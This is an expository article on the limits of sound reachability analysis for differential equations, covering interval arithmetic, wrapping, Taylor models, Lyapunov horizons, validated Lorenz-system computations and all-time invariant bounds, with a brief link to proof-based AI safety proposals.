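# Chaos, stiffness and long time horizons as limits on sound reachability

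## What a sound enclosure is and why it grows with time

Reachability analysis determines which states a system can get into. The system is usually described by differential equations, x′ = f(x), which give the rate of change of the state x as a function of x. The state might be the positions and velocities of a satellite, or the concentrations and temperature in a chemical reactor. An engineer who wants to know whether the reactor can overheat within an hour chooses an initial set of starting states that the answer must cover, often a small box around a measurement. The reachable set consists of all the states the modelled system can be in at a given time, or at any time up to it, from any of those starts. If the reachable set for the whole hour contains no overheated state, the modelled reactor cannot overheat in that hour.

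Exact reachable sets are available only for some special classes of linear system, as Iraky and Sogokon (2026) note in *TERA*, a paper on a software package of that name. For other systems, one computes a larger set. A sound enclosure is a computed set proved to contain the whole reachable set, with rounding and truncation errors accounted for. An enclosure that is too large may fail to rule out an accident that could never happen, but it will still include any accident that the model allows. Enclosures tend to grow with time until they are too large to be useful. The certifiable horizon is the longest time for which the sound enclosure is still small enough to settle the question asked.

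Chaos, stiffness and length of time all shorten that horizon. In a chaotic system, neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially. A system is stiff when it has fast-decaying motions but its solution otherwise changes slowly. The fast motions force a solver to take very small steps long after they have died away.

This matters for AI because some proposals, often grouped as guaranteed-safe AI, would let an AI system act only once there is a proof that the action is safe. The proof is relative to a world model, a mathematical or learned description of how the world responds to the system's actions. If the proof establishes a claim about a reachable set, it can extend no further ahead than the certifiable horizon.

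### Simulation and enclosure

An ordinary simulation approximates one trajectory from one starting state. Standard solvers estimate their error, but *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) points out that these estimates are not guaranteed and are sometimes unreliable. Running the simulation from a thousand starting states covers only a thousand of uncountably many. That may be excellent evidence, and it is enough for many engineering purposes, but it does not establish what happens to trajectories that start between those points.

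A verified solver computes with sets from the start. *Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes the output as a reachtube, which is a sequence of time-stamped sets that each contain every state the system can reach during its time interval. Reachtubes are quick to compute for easy problems. For example, Iraky and Sogokon's package takes 13 seconds on an ordinary computer to enclose a biochemical network with seven variables over 20 time units, starting from a small initial box.

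Enclosure methods use interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore applied to differential equations in the 1960s. It represents each number by a lower and an upper bound, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. The computer always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so rounding can widen an interval but cannot push the true value out of it.

### One verified step

The solver cuts the time span into short steps. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem with a Complete Validated Algorithm* (Zhang and Yap, 2025) states that practically all verified solvers alternate between the same two subroutines, one that finds a rough enclosure for the whole step and one that finds a refined enclosure for its end.

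The solver needs a rough enclosure because bounding the error of a step requires knowing where the trajectories go during that step, which is what the solver is trying to find out. It therefore guesses a box and tests the guess. Neher and colleagues give the example u′ = v and v′ = u², with u starting anywhere in [0.95, 1.05], v anywhere in [−1.05, −0.95], and a step of length h = 0.1. The solver takes the initial box and adds every displacement that the speeds in that box could produce in any time between 0 and 0.1. This gives u ∈ [0.845, 1.05] and v ∈ [−1.05, −0.839]. It then repeats the calculation using the speeds in the new, larger box, and here the second pass returns the same box. A box that reproduces itself (or shrinks) provably contains all the trajectories for the whole step. The test also proves that the solutions exist for that long, which no simulation establishes. If the box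 keeps growing, the solver has to try a shorter step, and this restriction is most severe for stiff systems.

The solver then refines the rough box. Taylor's theorem expresses the state at the end of the step as a polynomial in h plus a remainder. The remainder depends on where the trajectory was at some unknown moment during the step, so the solver uses the rough box to bound it. In the example, u at the end of the step equals u + 0.1v + 0.005u″, and since u″ = v′ = u², the rough box confines u″ to between 0.71 and 1.11. This gives u ∈ [0.848, 0.961], which is a little over half the width of the rough interval. Practical solvers use polynomials of much higher order, often around 20, so that the remainder is very small.

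After the step, the true set of end states is no longer a box, because it has turned, sheared and perhaps bent. The solver needs a shape it can store, so it encloses the result in a simple one and uses that as the initial set for the next step. The corners of the new shape contain states that no trajectory from the original initial set reaches, and the solver has to track those as well from then on.

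Zhang and Yap observe that earlier verified algorithms lack a proof that they will finish, although their output is proven correct if they do. A solver that stops without a result is still sound, but it certifies nothing. Zhang and Yap supply what they describe as the first algorithm of such generality that provably halts, assuming that solutions exist from every state in the initial box.

### Where the growth comes from

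Suppose an enclosure starts 0.01 wide and ends 1 wide. Part of the growth may be true spread, meaning that the trajectories themselves have moved apart. This part comes from the system, so even a perfect solver could not remove it.

Part of the enclosure's growth comes from rounding and truncation. The computer keeps perhaps sixteen digits and the solver drops the tail of the Taylor series, so to remain sound the solver must add a bound for both errors at every step. Using more digits and more terms reduces these errors but takes more computing time.

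The rest is overestimation by the method. One kind, the dependency problem, arises because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. Neher and colleagues give the example x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. The true range is [1/2, 2/3], but dividing [1, 2] by [2, 3] gives [1/3, 1], which is four times as wide. Rewriting the expression as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs only once, gives the exact range. The other kind is the wrapping effect, in which the enclosure grows because the method encloses a rotated or bent set in a simpler shape at each step.

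These contributions multiply one another, so the cause of a wide enclosure is hard to diagnose. Neumaier stresses in *Taylor forms* (2002) that wrapping also magnifies the bounds on rounding errors, so even a problem with exact starting data can end in a meaningless result.

Growth isn't inevitable, though. Neumaier reports a test that Rudolf Lohner ran with his solver AWA on a stable linear system with two variables. The enclosure settled at a width of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the wider variable by time 4.75 and stayed there up to time 1000. The system decays fast in one direction, which kept shrinking the errors, and the solver was good enough for its enclosure to reflect this. Moore's original method could not have done the same, because its enclosures widen at every step whatever the system does.

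### The rotating box

The standard demonstration of wrapping is also Moore's. It uses the equations u′ = v, v′ = −u, which describe a frictionless pendulum swinging through small angles. Every trajectory is a circle, and a square of starting states rotates about the origin, never changing size or shape.

A solver that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the square in a larger box after each step. A step of length h turns a square of half-width r through the angle h. The corner that started at (r, r) relative to the centre is then a horizontal distance r cos h + r sin h from the centre, so the smallest upright box around the turned square has half-width r(cos h + sin h). The next step turns this larger box, and the half-width grows by the same factor again.

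A full revolution takes 2π/h steps, so the total widening is (cos h + sin h) raised to the power 2π/h. With eight steps per revolution, the box widens by a factor of √2 each step and 16 over the revolution. Smaller steps make the widening worse, although they help in ordinary simulation. The factor is about 297 for h = 0.1 and about 503 for h = 0.01. For small h, the logarithm of cos h + sin h is close to h, so the total widening tends to e^(2π), or about 535.

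At a factor of 535 per revolution, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ (about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic) exceeds 1 within six revolutions, even though nothing in the system is spreading.

Real spread and wrapping can also occur together, and then wrapping looks just like instability. Neumaier gives an example of a linear system near an unstable resting point. Over each step of a certain length, true separations double along one direction and halve along another. The matrix that advances the state by one step has entries 6.2, −3.8, 6.3 and −3.7. Interval arithmetic cannot use the cancellation between the positive and negative entries, so the error bounds grow as if all four were positive, by a factor of 10 per step. An error of 10⁻¹⁵ then reaches 10⁻² after 13 steps, whereas true doubling would take about 43. Someone looking only at the enclosure would conclude that the system was more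 than three times as unstable as it is.

### Turning the box and bending it

When the set is a turning square, the solver can turn the box with it. It stores the set as a centre plus a matrix A applied to a fixed box, so each step changes A and leaves the box alone. The solver then only has to fit the new rounding and truncation error into the turned frame. In the pendulum example, this enlarges that tiny error by at most a factor of √2, and the solver adds it once. After a thousand steps, the excess is about the sum of a thousand tiny errors, whereas upright boxes would have multiplied the error at each step.

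This works very well for rotation but badly for most other motions. If the system stretches one direction and shrinks another, the stored shape becomes a long, thin parallelogram, the matrix A becomes nearly impossible to invert, and the method breaks down. Neher and colleagues regard this breakdown as the normal outcome. To prevent it, Lohner enclosed the parallelogram in a rotated rectangle whose long side follows the parallelogram's longest edge. The rectangle includes some extra area, but its axes are perpendicular, so its matrix can be inverted simply by transposing it. According to Zhang and Yap, specialists still consider this the best technique against wrapping, but nobody has properly studied how much computation it takes or how it behaves numerically when applied repeatedly.

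Nonlinear equations bend sets into crescents. Because a rectangle is convex and straight-sided, any rectangle around a crescent must also contain the empty space inside the curve, however well it is oriented. *Rigorous Reachability Analysis and Domain Decomposition of Taylor Models* (Berz and Makino, 2017) includes pictures in which even a well-fitted eight-cornered polygon covers visibly more than the set.

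Their alternative is the Taylor model: a polynomial in time and starting state plus an interval that bounds its error. In the example with u′ = v and v′ = u², write the starting state as u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, with a and b each between −0.05 and 0.05. Neher and colleagues compute that after one step of 0.1,

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079],

and after two steps,

u = 0.817551 + 1.03814a + 0.201905b + 0.01a² + [−0.000113, 0.000166].

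The formula still contains the symbols a and b, so it links each end state to the start it came from, and the solver has re-enclosed only the small error interval at the end. The a² term describes the set beginning to bend. At this point the set is about 0.124 wide in u, and the error interval accounts for roughly 0.2% of that width.

However, that interval slightly more than doubled between the first step and the second. Berz and Neumaier disagreed sharply about how much this matters. Berz had written of a practical elimination of the wrapping effect, but Neumaier called the claim unfounded because the error interval wraps like any other interval. Neumaier's criticism is plainly right for linear systems, where Neher and colleagues show that the error bounds of the simplest Taylor-model method have the same exponential growth as those of Moore's method.

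Berz and Makino had added two further devices by then. Shrink wrapping enlarges the polynomial slightly to absorb the error interval, which then restarts from zero, but it has trouble with the same needle-shaped sets that defeat the parallelogram method. Preconditioning splits the Taylor model into two nested ones and keeps the outer one in a well-behaved frame, much as Lohner's rectangles do. Current tools combine Taylor models with such devices, and it is the combination that deserves the good reputation Taylor models have on nonlinear problems with sizeable initial sets.

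### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon rule

If a solver had no overestimation and unlimited digits, its enclosures would reflect only the true spread of the trajectories. The usual measure of this spread is the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate (if λ is positive) or converge (if it is negative). For two trajectories that start a tiny distance d(0) apart, λ is the long-run value of (1/t) ln(d(t)/d(0)). A positive exponent in a system whose motion stays bounded is the usual sign of chaos.

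If an initial set of width w grows at this rate, its width at time t is w·e^(λt). Suppose the question at hand tolerates a width of at most W. The set reaches that width when w·e^(λT) = W, and taking logarithms gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(W/w).

The horizon grows only logarithmically with the initial accuracy. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy replaces w by w/10 and adds ln 10/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon, no matter how many improvements came before. With λ = 1 and a tolerance of 1, a starting width of 0.001 gives a horizon of 6.9 time units. A millionfold better measurement only triples the horizon, to 20.7.

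The rule applies to rounding too. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ introduced at the start behaves like an initial set of that width, so each extra digit of precision also extends the horizon by 2.3/λ. Anyone can compute with more digits, but the width of a measurement depends on the instruments. Overestimation raises the effective λ. In Neumaier's example, where doubling looks like tenfold growth, the true exponent is 1.5 and the apparent one is about 5, so the horizon shrinks in proportion.

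Rearranging the rule as w = W·e^(−λT) gives the accuracy needed for a chosen horizon. Similarly, with Zhang and Yap's algorithm, the user specifies how narrow the final enclosure must be, and the algorithm may shrink the initial box until it can meet that requirement. Neumaier credits P. Eijgenraam with proving that, in exact arithmetic and under natural conditions, a method close to Lohner's can enclose trajectories over any time span, provided the initial set is small enough for that span.

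Where the initial set cannot be made smaller, the solver can split it into pieces. Berz and Makino did this for the Duffing equation, a damped and driven oscillator that can behave chaotically, over a square of starting states four units on a side. They began with 144 boxes and let the program split any whose error interval grew too large. By time π it had 343 pieces, after about 20 minutes of computing at an accuracy of 10⁻⁵ and about 100 minutes at 10⁻¹⁰. Splitting reduces overestimation because small pieces bend less, but it cannot reduce true spread because the pieces together still cover at least the whole reachable set. Keeping each piece narrower than W requires a number of pieces that grows roughly like e^(λT), or faster when several directions are unstable.

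The horizon rule is an estimate, so a sound bound cannot rest on it. Ziehmann (2000), in *Localized Lyapunov exponents and the prediction of predictability*, notes that the exponent is a global average, taken in the limits of long time and vanishingly small uncertainty, so it is of limited use in judging a particular forecast. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* finds that the assumption of growth at rate λ is often incorrect even while a system is still predictable. The formula also fails at long times, because the separation cannot keep growing once it is as large as the attractor, the set of states towards which trajectories settle in the long run.

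A sound solver has to cover the worst trajectory in the set, so it needs a growth rate that holds for every trajectory over the whole time span. Zhang and Yap use the logarithmic norm μ, which bounds how fast any two neighbouring trajectories in a region can separate at any instant. Distances then grow by at most a factor of e^(μt) over time t, and a negative μ proves that the set is shrinking. Cyranka and colleagues instead bound the total stretching over a step. If no separation grows by more than a factor Λ, a ball of radius δ ends up inside a ball of radius Λδ. Dividing the logarithm of Λ by the elapsed time gives a finite-time Lyapunov exponent that holds for the entire set.

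Another of Neumaier's test problems, a nonlinear one with two variables, shows how far such local rates can depart from the average. The trajectories tested are periodic, so their long-run exponent is zero and the horizon rule sets no limit. But each passes twice per period through a region where neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially, and it stays there longer the closer it comes to the region's unstable resting point. Lohner ran AWA from two starting points. The enclosure stayed accurate to 0.01 for about 20 periods from the one at distance 2⁻⁸ from the resting point, but it lasted only about one period from the one at distance 2⁻¹⁶. Because the initial set was a single point in both runs, some of that loss is probably AWA's own overestimation.

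## The Lorenz system: enclosing a chaotic path

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations on which people still test solvers for chaotic systems:

x′ = σ(y − x)

y′ = rx − y − xz

z′ = xy − bz

The usual constants are σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3. The equations greatly simplify those for a layer of fluid heated from below. Roughly, x measures how fast the fluid turns over, while y and z describe how its temperature varies. The state never settles down. It circles one of two unstable resting points, (6√2, 6√2, 27) and (−6√2, −6√2, 27), then crosses to the other, seemingly at random. One loop takes about three-quarters of a time unit. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906, so small separations grow by a factor of about 2.5 per time unit on average.

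A solver may have to follow the trajectory from a single, exactly known starting point, or enclose the trajectories from a box of starting points. In the first task, the only errors are the solver's own, and computing with more digits always helps. In the second, the trajectories themselves move apart, and extra digits cannot prevent that.

### One exactly known starting point

Ellen Fetter ran Lorenz's original calculations on a computer that kept six digits and computed one time step per second. The runs went up to time 60, but according to Kehlet and Logg's *Long-Time Computability of the Lorenz System*, they could only have been accurate up to about time 25.

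The textbook error bound is far more pessimistic than that. It uses the Lipschitz constant L, which limits the difference in velocity that a given difference in state can produce. An initial error ε can then grow to at most a constant times e^(LT)·ε by time T. Kehlet and Logg find that L is about 33 for the Lorenz system. With 16-digit arithmetic, ε is about 10⁻¹⁶, and the bound reaches 1 when 33T = ln 10¹⁶ ≈ 36.8, or T ≈ 1.1. The bound is valid but nearly useless, since any standard solver gives the right answer up to about time 25.

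Kehlet and Logg measured how errors actually grow by solving an auxiliary linear equation backwards from the final time. Its solution at each earlier moment gives the factor by which an error made at that moment grows by the end. Over 1,000 time units, an error in the starting state grows by a factor of about 10³⁸⁸. This is an average growth of 10^(0.388T) over time T, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of 0.89. Errors grow very quickly at some times and shrink at others. The Lipschitz bound fails so early because it uses the fastest growth rate at every moment.

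If an error of 10⁻ⁿ grows like 10^(0.4T), it reaches 1 at T = n/0.4 = 2.5n, so each digit of precision adds about 2.5 time units. This gives 15 units for Lorenz's six digits and 40 for sixteen. Kehlet and Logg's more careful estimates are 25 and 50, because the constant multiplying the exponential is small.

With a fixed number of digits, taking smaller steps extends the horizon only up to a point, after which it makes the answer worse. A smaller step reduces the truncation error but requires more steps, which adds rounding errors. These partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so their total grows in proportion to one over the square root of the step length. Kehlet and Logg think this limit is why many people believed that nobody could compute the system over long times.

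Computing with more digits does not help if the method has a low order, meaning that its error falls only slowly as the step shrinks. Liao and Wang (2013), in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, cite an estimate that the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method would need steps of 10⁻¹⁷⁰ and about 3 × 10¹⁶⁰ years of computing to reach time 1,000. Kehlet and Logg reached it with a method of order 200, steps of 0.0037 and 420 digits.

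Others have since gone further with Taylor series of very high order. Liao and Wang reached time 10,000 after nine days on 1,200 processors. Hristov, Hristova and colleagues reached 7,000 with 192 processor cores in *Parallelizing multiple precision Taylor series method for integrating the Lorenz system* (2020), and within a few months they had reached 11,000 with 256 cores (*On the efficient parallel computing of long term reliable trajectories*, 2021). Each group repeated its calculation at a higher order and, in the longer runs, with more digits, and accepted the result only as far as the two runs agreed.

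| Run | End time | Digits | Order | Checking run | Time units per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kehlet and Logg | 1,000 | 420 | 200 | 420 digits, order 198 | 2.4 |
| Hristov and colleagues, 2020 | 7,000 | 3,374 | 2,700 | 3,510 digits, order 2,800 | 2.1 |
| Liao and Wang | 10,000 | 4,180 | 3,500 | 4,515 digits, order 3,600 | 2.4 |
| Hristov and colleagues, 2021 | 11,000 | 4,566 | 5,240 | 4,778 digits, order 5,490 | 2.4 |

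Kehlet and Logg predicted that 4,200 digits would be enough to reach time 10,000, and Liao and Wang then used 4,180. Hristov and colleagues fitted their test runs with the formula T = 2.55K − 81, where T is the time reached and K is the number of digits. That slope corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of 0.903. The horizon rule therefore works well for a single trajectory over these very long times.

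The computation needed grows steeply with the time horizon, but not exponentially. A run twice as long needs twice as many steps, about twice the order and twice the digits. Hristov and colleagues note that the work in each step grows with the square of the order. Since arithmetic on longer numbers is also slower, doubling the horizon takes at least sixteen times as much work.

### Checked solutions and validated ones

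Each of these four results is a numerical solution that agrees with another numerical solution. None is a sound enclosure, because no proved bound covers the rounding and truncation errors. Kehlet and Logg proved a general error formula, but they evaluated it with ordinary numerical estimates of the growth factors, so they call the agreement and the formula together "strong evidence" that their solution is accurate.

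Agreement between the two runs is very strong evidence, because chaos would soon amplify a mistake in even the thousandth digit until they visibly disagreed. Hristov and colleagues also started their 2021 run from Liao and Wang's starting point and reproduced their values up to time 10,000, using variable steps where Liao and Wang had used fixed ones. Still, these numbers cannot be used in a proof.

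Validated solvers have much shorter published horizons. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) reports a run of CAPD, a widely used validated solver, on a Lorenz system with b = 2.5 instead of 8/3. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, the enclosure blew up after 25 time units. Rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ growing at the average rate of about 0.9 would have taken about 41 units to reach 1. The apparent growth rate was therefore nearer 1.5, and the extra growth comes from enclosing every error instead of estimating it.

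Most of the gap between 25 and 11,000 comes from the number of digits. CAPD's run covered about 1.6 time units per digit, against 2.4 for the longest unvalidated run. At 1.6 units per digit, 4,566 digits would carry an enclosure to about time 7,000, but this extrapolates from a single failed run. According to the 2016 paper, an interval method with arbitrary precision can in principle make the enclosure of a trajectory as narrow as one likes.

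According to *Analytic continuation of local (un)stable manifolds with rigorous computer assisted error bounds* (2017), which carries whole curves of Lorenz states forward, high precision alone does not control the growth of errors in a validated solver. The user also has to tune the integrator. Longer steps reduce how often interval arithmetic adds overestimation, but they are harder to validate.

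Van der Hoeven (2025), in *Certifying trajectories of dynamical systems*, computes a very long trajectory first and certifies it afterwards. The method cuts an ordinary high-precision solution into short pieces and guesses a narrow enclosure for the state at each cut. A validated solver then bounds what happens over each piece, including how a small change at its start affects its end. If the combined bounds fit inside the guessed enclosures, the guesses are correct and the whole trajectory is certified. Otherwise, the program widens the guesses and tries again.

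The pieces are short and independent, so many processors can check them at once. But multiplying their effects one after another can make the error bounds grow very quickly, much as the rotating box did. Combining neighbouring pieces in pairs instead, then pairs of pairs, keeps the loss of precision proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps.

No such scheme can avoid the system's sensitivity to starting errors. Van der Hoeven points out that the number of bits must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which those errors grow. For the Lorenz system at time 1,000, Kehlet and Logg's factor of 10³⁸⁸ implies about 1,290 bits, before any allowance for overestimation.

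### From a point to a box

Liao and Wang argued that a real fluid could not have a starting state defined to thousands of digits. The random motion of molecules makes the average temperature of a body of air fluctuate, and they calculate a relative fluctuation of about 10⁻¹⁹ even for a cube of air 10 kilometres on a side. A reliable trajectory of the Lorenz system up to time 10,000 would need a starting state accurate to about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰.

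They then computed three Lorenz trajectories whose starting values of z differed by only 10⁻²⁰, using 1,000 digits so that numerical error played no part. The three agreed until about time 51 and then separated. The horizon rule gives nearly the same time, ln(10²⁰)/0.906 ≈ 50.8. The Lorenz equations are too crude a model of air to take this result literally, but the arithmetic applies to any physical system with a similar exponent. A bound meant to cover a real starting state has to cover at least a small box of starting states.

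Measurement errors are far larger than 10⁻²⁰. In *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations*, Makino and Berz started from a box centred on (15, 15, 36) with a half-width of 0.01 in each direction. Lohner's solver AWA, which stores the set as a parallelepiped or a rotated box, broke down at about time 1.5. Makino and Berz's solver, which uses Taylor models, easily passed time 5.

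The Lorenz equations can be used to test the wrapping effect in isolation. Makino and Berz write the second equation as y′ = x(28 − z) − y, so that no variable occurs twice on the right-hand side of any equation. Interval arithmetic then evaluates each right-hand side without the dependency problem. Wrapping remains, but Taylor models confine it to their small error interval.

Even a perfect solver would soon have run into the true spread. At the average rate, a half-width of 0.01 grows to 10 after

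T = ln(10/0.01)/0.906 ≈ 7.6 time units.

By then the set spans about half the attractor's extent in x, and no sound enclosure can be any narrower. Measuring the initial state ten times more accurately would delay this by only 2.5 time units.

However, the average rate can be quite misleading for a particular box. In *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), Zhang and Yap ran several solvers from a box with the same centre, (15, 15, 36), and a half-width of 0.001. After one time unit, their solver and two established ones all gave a half-width of about 0.04 in z. This is about 40 times the initial half-width, whereas the average exponent predicts a factor of 2.5. Since three different methods agree so closely, nearly all of this growth must be real. Over the next three time units, the half-width grew by less than a factor of three, to at most 0.11.

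This makes AWA's failure more understandable, because it came just after exceptionally rapid stretching. If Makino and Berz's larger box stretched in proportion, its true half-width was already about 0.4 at time 1. Because so much of the growth came early, 7.6 units may also be a slight overestimate for this box.

### Covering the box with smaller ones

If one enclosure around the whole set fails, the solver can split the starting box, as in the Duffing example, but it is hard to know how finely to split it.

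Zhang and Yap's first complete algorithm, from 2025, avoided this question by shrinking the starting box until the final enclosure was narrow enough. For the Lorenz system up to time 1, requests for narrower results made it reduce the starting half-width from 0.001 to 0.0003 and then to 0.0001. Each result bounded only the trajectories from the smaller box, so it did not cover all the starting points consistent with a measurement accurate to within 0.001.

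Their 2026 algorithm covers the whole starting box. Given that box, a time and a tolerance ε, it returns a collection of boxes whose union contains every possible end state and extends no more than ε beyond the true set in any coordinate. The algorithm first tries the whole starting box. If it would have to shrink the box to meet the tolerance, it instead halves the box in every coordinate and treats the parts separately. In three dimensions, each split produces eight parts. Like the first algorithm, this one provably halts.

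With the starting half-width of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, the new algorithm reached time 4 in about four seconds. CAPD stopped without producing an output, and VNODE-LP, another established validated solver, stopped because its step size became too small. The simplest baseline method had not finished after 30 minutes.

These results are stronger evidence for splitting the starting box than for a better way of enclosing a single box. CAPD and VNODE-LP each had to handle the whole starting box as one piece. In the 2025 tests, CAPD took 0.0019 seconds to reach time 1, while Zhang and Yap's program took 0.053 seconds from the same small box and gave a wider result. Their program spent much of the extra time finding a suitable box and building the tubes around trajectories that the halting proof requires. A user could split the box by hand and run CAPD on every part. The 2026 comparison also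 leaves out Makino and Berz's Taylor-model solver, which had passed time 5 from a box ten times as wide.

Another reservation about soundness is that Zhang and Yap's programs use ordinary machine arithmetic. A fully rigorous version with arbitrary precision is still only planned. Errors in tools that claim soundness come up again with the Robertson reaction.

The price of covering is the number of boxes. Zhang and Yap prove that, for n variables, the algorithm needs at most on the order of

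(2w·e^(μT)/ε)ⁿ

separate enclosures. Here w is the width of the starting box, and μ is a bound on the logarithmic norm over the whole region that the trajectories visit. The count can therefore grow exponentially with time, and the exponent is multiplied by the number of variables.

For the Lorenz system, μ is much larger than the average exponent. At the starting point (15, 15, 36), μ is about 2.1. At (−0.43, −0.81, 8.14), which Kehlet and Logg's trajectory reaches at time 200, it is about 10. With μ = 10 and three variables, each extra time unit multiplies the bound by e³⁰, or about 10¹³.

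Actual counts are far smaller. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*, report that eight boxes were enough for the Lorenz system at time 1, a single split in each direction. This version tightens enclosures both by bisecting the time steps and by following a Taylor approximation from the centre of the box and proving that the true trajectory stays within a tube of known radius around it. Without bisection, the program needed between 211 and 246 boxes and took at least 30 times as long. Without the tubes, it still needed only eight boxes but took about six times as long.

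Even so, exponential growth eventually makes the number of pieces too large to handle. Suppose a program starts from Makino and Berz's box and must produce pieces with a half-width of 1 at time 20. At the average rate, the set stretches by a factor of about 7 × 10⁷, so a starting half-width of 0.01 grows to about 7 × 10⁵. Since only one direction stretches on average, about 700,000 pieces might be enough if the program split the box along that direction alone. Splitting equally finely in all three directions would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ pieces.

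By time 20 the pieces together cover much of the attractor, so their union shows little more than that the state is somewhere on it. The all-time bounds in the next section prove that with far less computation. A cover remains useful over such a long horizon only if the user later learns which piece of the starting box contained the true state.

Zhang and Yap have also tried to reduce the number of dimensions. Trajectories cannot cross, so the surface of the starting box becomes the surface of the final set. They therefore follow only the surface and fill in the interior afterwards, which turns a three-dimensional problem into a two-dimensional one. This was faster in several of their two-variable tests, but for the Lorenz system at time 4 it took 12.6 seconds instead of 4.0. They acknowledge that finding the interior is hard in higher dimensions.

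The method can produce far more boxes than necessary, even when the system is not chaotic. In another of their examples, the true final set is a short arc of a parabola. No single convex shape can fit the arc closely, so it makes sense to cover it with many small boxes. But for a tolerance of 0.02 the program produced 46,421 boxes, when a few hundred small squares placed along the curve would have been enough.

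### Shadowing

Ordinary Lorenz simulations often run far past time 50 and produce pictures that look right. Kehlet and Logg observe that an inaccurate solution stays close to the attractor but is in the wrong place on it. According to shadowing theory, such a solution can still be meaningful because a true trajectory from a slightly different starting point may stay close to it.

Suppose a rounding error shifts the computed state by 10⁻¹⁶ at time 10. If the shift is in a contracting direction, it shrinks away. If it is in the stretching direction, a slightly different starting point would have led to the shifted state. Separations grow about 9,000-fold in ten time units, so moving the starting point by about 10⁻²⁰ is enough. Later errors need even smaller corrections, so the total correction can stay tiny however long the run lasts.

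The classical shadowing lemma makes this precise for uniformly hyperbolic systems, in which stretching and contracting directions remain clearly separated everywhere. Liao and Wang stress that hardly any system of practical interest meets this condition. The Lorenz attractor does not, because it contains a resting point at the origin. Liao and Wang also cite systems in which true trajectories stay near computed ones only for a short time. Still, one can sometimes prove directly that a true trajectory lies near a particular computed one. Kehlet and Logg mention rigorous work of this kind on the Lorenz system that covered a longer time than any previously published solution from a given starting point, but "for unknown initial data".

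That last condition is why shadowing cannot replace a sound enclosure. Shadowing proves that some true trajectory stays near the computed one, but a safety bound has to cover the trajectory from the given start, or every trajectory from a given box. Shadowing is more useful for proving that a system is unsafe. If a computed trajectory goes well inside the unsafe region, and the true trajectory near it provably starts in the initial set, then the system can enter the unsafe region.

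Liao and Wang describe an experiment that shows how much the exact start can matter. Li and colleagues lowered r below 24.06, where the motion is no longer chaotic in the long run and the computed trajectories settled at one of the two resting points. They computed the trajectory from a single start, (5, 5, 10), with 29 standard methods and time steps from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹. As they varied the step, the final resting point switched back and forth, apparently at random, with each point reached about equally often. Each computed path might well have a true path close by, but the true path from (5, 5, 10) leads to only one of the two points.

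## The Lorenz attractor: bounds that hold for all time

A sound enclosure of the Lorenz trajectories from a small starting box soon grows as large as the attractor. But a few lines of algebra are enough to prove that these trajectories never leave a certain ball, and the proof does not require computing any of them.

### A ball that no trajectory leaves

An invariant set is a set that no trajectory leaves once it is inside. To find one for the Lorenz system, take the squared distance from the point (0, 0, σ + r):

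V = x² + y² + (z − σ − r)²

Along a trajectory, V changes at the rate V′ = 2xx′ + 2yy′ + 2(z − σ − r)z′. When the Lorenz equations are substituted for x′, y′ and z′, the terms in xyz cancel. The terms in xy cancel too, which is the reason for placing the centre at height σ + r. This leaves

V′ = −2σx² − 2y² − 2bz² + 2b(σ + r)z.

At the standard parameters σ + r is 38, and adding 2V to both sides gives

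V′ + 2V = −18x² − (10/3)z² + (152/3)z + 2888.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0 and z = 7.6, where it is just over 3080.5. At every state, therefore,

V′ ≤ −2(V − 1540.3).

If V is above 1540.3, the excess shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t), so trajectories that start outside the ball V ≤ 1540.3 approach it exponentially. The ball, which has a radius of about 39.25, is also invariant, so trajectories that start inside never leave. The starting point (15, 15, 36) used in the earlier tests has V = 454, so the boxes around it lie well inside the ball.

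The ball keeps x and y between −39.25 and 39.25, and z between −1.25 and 77.25. If the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 40, the modelled system is safe forever and the certifiable horizon is infinite. If they are those with x ≥ 30, the ball does not show whether the system is safe, because it contains some of those states, although simulated trajectories on the attractor only reach an x of about 20. A tighter invariant set might show this. But no invariant set around the attractor can show whether x will be positive at time 20, because the attractor includes states with both positive and negative x. The ball also does not show how much time a trajectory spends in each part of it.

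The bound also tolerates errors in the model. If an unknown disturbance, varying in any way over time, adds a velocity of size at most D to the Lorenz equations, the same calculation gives an invariant ball of radius (D + √(D² + 4R²))/2, where R is the original radius of 39.25. With D = 1, the radius only rises to 39.75. Individual trajectories are far more sensitive, as Liao and Wang's experiment with tiny changes in the starting state showed.

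Any barrier certificate, not only one based on a ball, is enough for a safety proof of this kind. A barrier certificate is a function B whose level set provably separates all trajectories from the unsafe states. B must be zero or negative on the initial set and positive on every unsafe state, and the equations must prevent it from rising above zero along any trajectory. For the unsafe states x ≥ 40, B = V − 1540.3 meets these conditions.

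### Bounds on long-run averages

Sometimes the question is about an average. In Lorenz's model, for example, the long-run mean of z is proportional to the heat that the moving fluid carries.

Let Φ be the quantity of interest and let V now be any smooth function of the state. Along a trajectory, V changes at the rate f·∇V, which is the sum of each velocity component times the slope of V in that direction. The average of this rate from time 0 to time T is the total change in V divided by T. Since the trajectory stays in a bounded region, V stays bounded too, and the average rate tends to zero. Adding f·∇V to Φ therefore leaves its long-run average unchanged. If

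Φ + f·∇V ≤ U at every state,

then the long-run average of Φ is at most U on every trajectory. A function V used in this way is an auxiliary function. One only has to check the inequality state by state, which requires no trajectories.

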